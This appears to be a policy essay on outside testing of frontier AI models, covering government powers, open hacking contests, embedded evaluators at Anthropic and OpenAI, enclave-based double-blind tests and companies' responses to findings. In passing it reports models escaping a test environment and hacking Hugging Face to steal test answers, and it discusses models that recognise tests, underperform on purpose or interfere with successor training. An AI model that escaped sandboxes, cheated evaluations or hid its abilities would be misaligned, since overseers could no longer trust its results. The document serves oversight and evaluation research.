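Some of the knowledge needed to judge a test of a model's weapons capabilities is secret. A company can't easily find out which steps in making a pathogen most real attackers fail at, and shouldn't publish the answer if it does. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that outside assessment may be particularly helpful in classified areas, where developers may lack data or expertise.

Governments can also compel a company to cooperate. According to Riegler and colleagues, the European Commission's AI Office has been able since August 2026 to demand information about the most advanced general-purpose models, run its own evaluations (including by requesting access to a model), and restrict a model's availability if necessary.

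These powers would have settled some earlier disputes quickly. An official could have asked OpenAI for the turn limit behind GPT-5.6 Sol's curve on ExploitBench, or for the exact version and computation behind o3's 25% on FrontierMath. But an office that can request access also needs staff with the skill to use it. Building Naptime required specialists, and improving GPT-4o's scaffold took several weeks of work. An office without such people would probably have accepted the original scores.

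In the United States, testing before release still depends largely on voluntary agreements. AI CERTs' *AI Policy* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, announced partnerships with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar partnerships. The long hacking runs by Britain's AISI are the best example so far of a government tester finding what a normal setup missed.

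A dispute in June 2026 shows how much can depend on a government test. A US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to comply. Anthropic believed the order was prompted by a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. The jailbreak was essentially a request to read some code and fix its flaws. CAISI researchers then tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong". Riegler and colleagues recount that the government lifted the order, with conditions, on 30 June, about three weeks after imposing it.

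Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. If so, the finding behind the order didn't show how much the jailbroken model added to what attackers already had. CAISI's favourable verdict is also limited, because it is a negative result that depends on how hard the researchers tried.

The best objection to government testing is that outsiders can't check a secret test. Glazunov and Brand found the faults in Meta's hacking test because Meta had published it. A classified test with the same faults could reassure ministers for years. A government agency might also have conflicting interests, such as keeping its country's companies ahead or saving a new hacking ability for its own use. Joint tests by several countries' institutes, like those on Cybench, reduce both problems, at least where the countries can share what they know.

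### Many testers and open contests

Suppose one competent team has a 30% chance of finding the setup that brings out a hidden ability. If five teams work independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If all five use the same scaffold and the same prompts, the chance stays close to 30%. A developer that hires five contractors and gives them all its own test software therefore gains much less than it would from five independent teams.

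Open contests are a cheap way to try a variety of approaches to testing a model. In 2025, Palisade opened two hacking competitions to AI agents and offered prizes. Anyone could choose a model and try to get the best performance out of it. About 400 teams entered the first competition, AI vs. Humans, and about 8,000 entered the second, Cyber Apocalypse. The best AI teams finished in the top 5% and top 10%, respectively, and Palisade paid out $7,500 in total. Palisade used the human teams' times to estimate that AI agents could reliably solve exercises that take a typical participant up to about an hour.

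That is about a fifth of the cost of running Mythos Preview through ExploitBench once. The comparison favors the contests because the entrants did much of the work unpaid. Contest ranks depend on how many casual teams signed up, so the one-hour estimate is more informative than the percentages.

A contest of this kind would have caught most of the errors in early hacking tests, because entrants have a strong incentive to add tools, extend the turn limit and try again. It would have missed errors involving unreleased models or refusals, because entrants can use only the models that the public can buy.

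Open contests are also less suited to biology, whatever the prize. Organisers can publish a winning method for breaking into a practice system because it does little harm, but a method for getting a model's help with a pathogen is itself dangerous. For biology, a developer would have to invite fewer teams, vet them and keep their methods secret, which would lose some of the variety that made the contest worthwhile.

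A yearly contest would also provide some of the retesting after release that UK AISI recommends, because entrants would use methods invented since the previous contest.

### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. By then the company may have used the model internally for months, during which a misaligned model could interfere with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test from outside. And a model may recognise that it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in tests a poorer guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

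Apollo's main example is an incident that began inside OpenAI. In July 2026, the company disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test they were taking (Fortune, 2026). A score based on stolen answers is useless, but the theft was strong evidence of hacking ability. Holz pointed out in the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?* that nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified this or similar incidents.

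Apollo's solution is to use embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with much the same access as employees. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit such evaluators. The arrangements that followed differ considerably.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work with "employee-like access". Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reported that METR's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compared the scheme to the resident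 inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. The comparison is generous, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors.

OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

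| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests and records |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
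| Other limits on publishing | No veto by Anthropic | OpenAI must confirm what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Right to comment on the limits | May say whether redactions were justified | May explain how they affect its conclusions | May report if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Critics told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that OpenAI's scheme falls far short of what the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for such work exist yet. In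 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but also concluded that the scheme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

The restriction on conversations makes weak tests harder to find. If an engineer mentions over lunch that half the hacking test runs crashed, an evaluator learns of a problem that might take weeks to find in the records.

An embedded evaluator with good access could have caught several errors that outsiders could only guess at. OpenAI thought GPT-5 had probably done badly on the company's simulated networks because its runs ended early, and an evaluator with the records could have checked those runs and repeated them with a different prompt. The evaluator could also compare the company's settings for marketing benchmarks with its settings for dangerous-capability tests, which outsiders almost never have the information to do.

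Embedded evaluators would be less likely to catch a fault in the company's overall approach if they used the company's test software. Transluce has the right to use some of its own tools and tests, which reduces this risk.

OpenAI's first phase may still do little for dangerous-capability testing, because it focuses on alignment and safeguards. Apollo will look for attempts by models to undermine the company's controls, and Transluce will review tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. METR will run elicitation experiments, but they will focus on misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. These experiments could help expose a model that deliberately underperforms, but they are a less direct way to find out whether a biology score is low because the prompt was poor.

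Six people working for four months put in about 480 working days, which is at least a serious effort compared with roughly 800 for the attacker group based on the European code. Few outside assessments have come as close to that figure, though Apollo will spend its time on a different threat.

### Why access is not enough

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make the results of this new access useful. The gpt-oss models illustrate the title's distinction between access and evidence. Everyone had complete access to the weights, but testers still published scores that were far too low.

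To test a developer's claim that its effort was sufficient, an evaluator needs to use its access to try changes that could raise the model's score, such as adding a debugger, multiplying the token budget by 20 and fine-tuning the model. The evaluator can then report how far the score moved. Spending six weeks reading test plans would only let the evaluator tell the public that the plans look sensible.

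The testers' skill matters too, as does whether others can repeat their work. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, made both points about Anthropic's arrangement with METR, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Tests are difficult to repeat when they involve an internal checkpoint that nobody else can run. A second embedded team could repeat them, or the first team could rerun some of them on the released model and publish enough detail for others to do the same.

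A developer could also measure its evaluators' skill directly. It could hide an ability in a model behind a password, as Greenblatt and colleagues did, include that model among the real ones, and see whether the evaluators find the ability. If they miss it, their failure to find dangerous abilities in the real models is weaker evidence than it seemed that those models have none.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

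### Keeping the test secret from the developer

An outside tester who sends questions to a company's servers reveals them to the company, which could then train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. If the company instead gave the tester its model, it would risk having the model copied. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that good outside testing needs to protect both sides.

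In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial of a technical solution. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it. The model answers the questions inside an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose hardware keeps its contents hidden from everyone, including the computer's owner. The hardware also produces cryptographic proof of what is running there. The evaluators never see the model's weights, and Google never sees the questions.

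*PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the trial. It was published by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the trial's software. The auditing organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025, on unpublished questions. Google could see neither the questions nor the model's replies. This was the first such trial in which both sides had something real to protect. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and AISI had used only public material: the old model GPT-2 and part of a published set of biology questions.

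The method mainly addresses contamination, which makes scores too high. When the concern is that a score is too low, the secrecy has mixed effects. A company that has seen the questions could train its model to fail or refuse them without removing the underlying ability, and the enclave prevents this. The enclave would also let a government use classified questions without showing them to the company.

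However, Google also couldn't have noticed a fault in the evaluators' setup. Anthropic was able to suggest a better prompt for Claude 2.1 because it could see the test. If an evaluator's software had cut off Gemini's replies or misread their format inside the enclave, only the evaluator could have found out. Double-blind testing would therefore not have helped with Phi-4's unreadable JSON, and could have made an error like the one with gpt-oss harder to correct. A sensible precaution is to first run a few harmless practice questions in the same format outside the enclave, where both sides can read the replies.

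The trial also used prepared questions, whereas thorough elicitation means trying one approach, reading the result and using it to choose the next. An evaluator could in principle do this inside an enclave, with tools and fine-tuning, but the software would have to be far more complicated than the software needed to run a list of questions.

### Payment and control over publication

Anthropic's conditions for an independent evaluator include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Its agreement with Accenture will show how strictly it applies them. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but it makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a finding that slowed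 adoption would hurt Accenture as well as Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing, equipment and workspace. This leaves some dependence, because a tester whose computing budget comes from the developer can't run longer tests than the developer agrees to pay for. That seriously limits elicitation, even if the tester's judgement is independent.

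An independent evaluator can be hard to distinguish from a supplier. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz describes its role as close to contract work. He also notes a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose. It argues for embedded evaluators and also works as one, which is a reason to check its arguments carefully but not to dismiss them.

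A pooled fund would remove most of these links. Developers could pay in according to their size, and a public body could choose the evaluator and set the budget. The evaluator would then have no reason to please the company it was testing, although it might still want to please the body that chose it.

A company that controls publication can bias the public record even when everything published is true. If it could block any report it disliked, readers would see only the reassuring ones and couldn't tell how many were missing. METR's agreement with Anthropic rules this out, and METR has already published work that was uncomfortable for the company. According to NPR, a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development raised concerns about how close companies were to having AI build its successors.

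Earlier agreements gave companies more control. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR got access to each participating company's most capable internal models and wrote private reports, and the companies then approved which non-public information could appear in the public one. In 2025, OpenAI reviewed a METR post about its testing of gpt-oss before publication. METR (2025) disclosed that its conclusions had not changed, but that it had removed a reference to an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper because OpenAI considered drafts confidential. The draft was relevant to how OpenAI had responded to METR's request for clear criteria for its danger thresholds, and readers know the reference was removed only because METR disclosed it.

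*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, which also give companies time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. This is normal practice for security flaws, since early publication would help attackers. It makes less sense for a capability score that turned out to be too low, because the model still has the ability and the company mainly has to decide whether its safeguards are strong enough. Delaying publication in that case would be reasonable only if the company held back or restricted the model in the meantime.

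Transluce's agreement not to publish results about internal-only models would be especially awkward for capability tests, since those models may be the most capable. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, but the public won't be able to check how the committee responds.

### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

A correct finding does little good if the developer ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, examined 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identified 1,120 distinct findings, of which 211 described a possible safety hazard in a particular model or developer.

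Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. Casper and colleagues found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of them, or 86%. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly linked to the finding. They found some uptake in public policy for 40 of the 211 hazards, but only one case led to binding action.

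The 86% is the share of findings (154 of 179) with no documented response, and companies may fix problems without crediting whoever found them. To have acted on half of all the findings, companies would need to have quietly fixed about 65 of those 154, or 42%. That is possible, since companies often describe safeguards in general terms, and naming the attack that prompted one could help other attackers. But outsiders can't confirm undocumented fixes, and a developer that wants credit for acting on findings could easily publish the evidence.

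A published reply to reviewers can be short. METR notes that after it and others reviewed OpenAI's method for testing gpt-oss, OpenAI listed in the model card which recommendations it had adopted and why. Outsiders could then judge the reasons.

Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that companies would respond more consistently if there were formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. A simple procedure for underestimated abilities could apply whenever an outside tester gets a higher score than the developer did. The developer would have a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, to adopt the higher score in its safety argument or publish a reason for rejecting it. A regulator with the AI Office's powers could then rerun the test and decide who was right.
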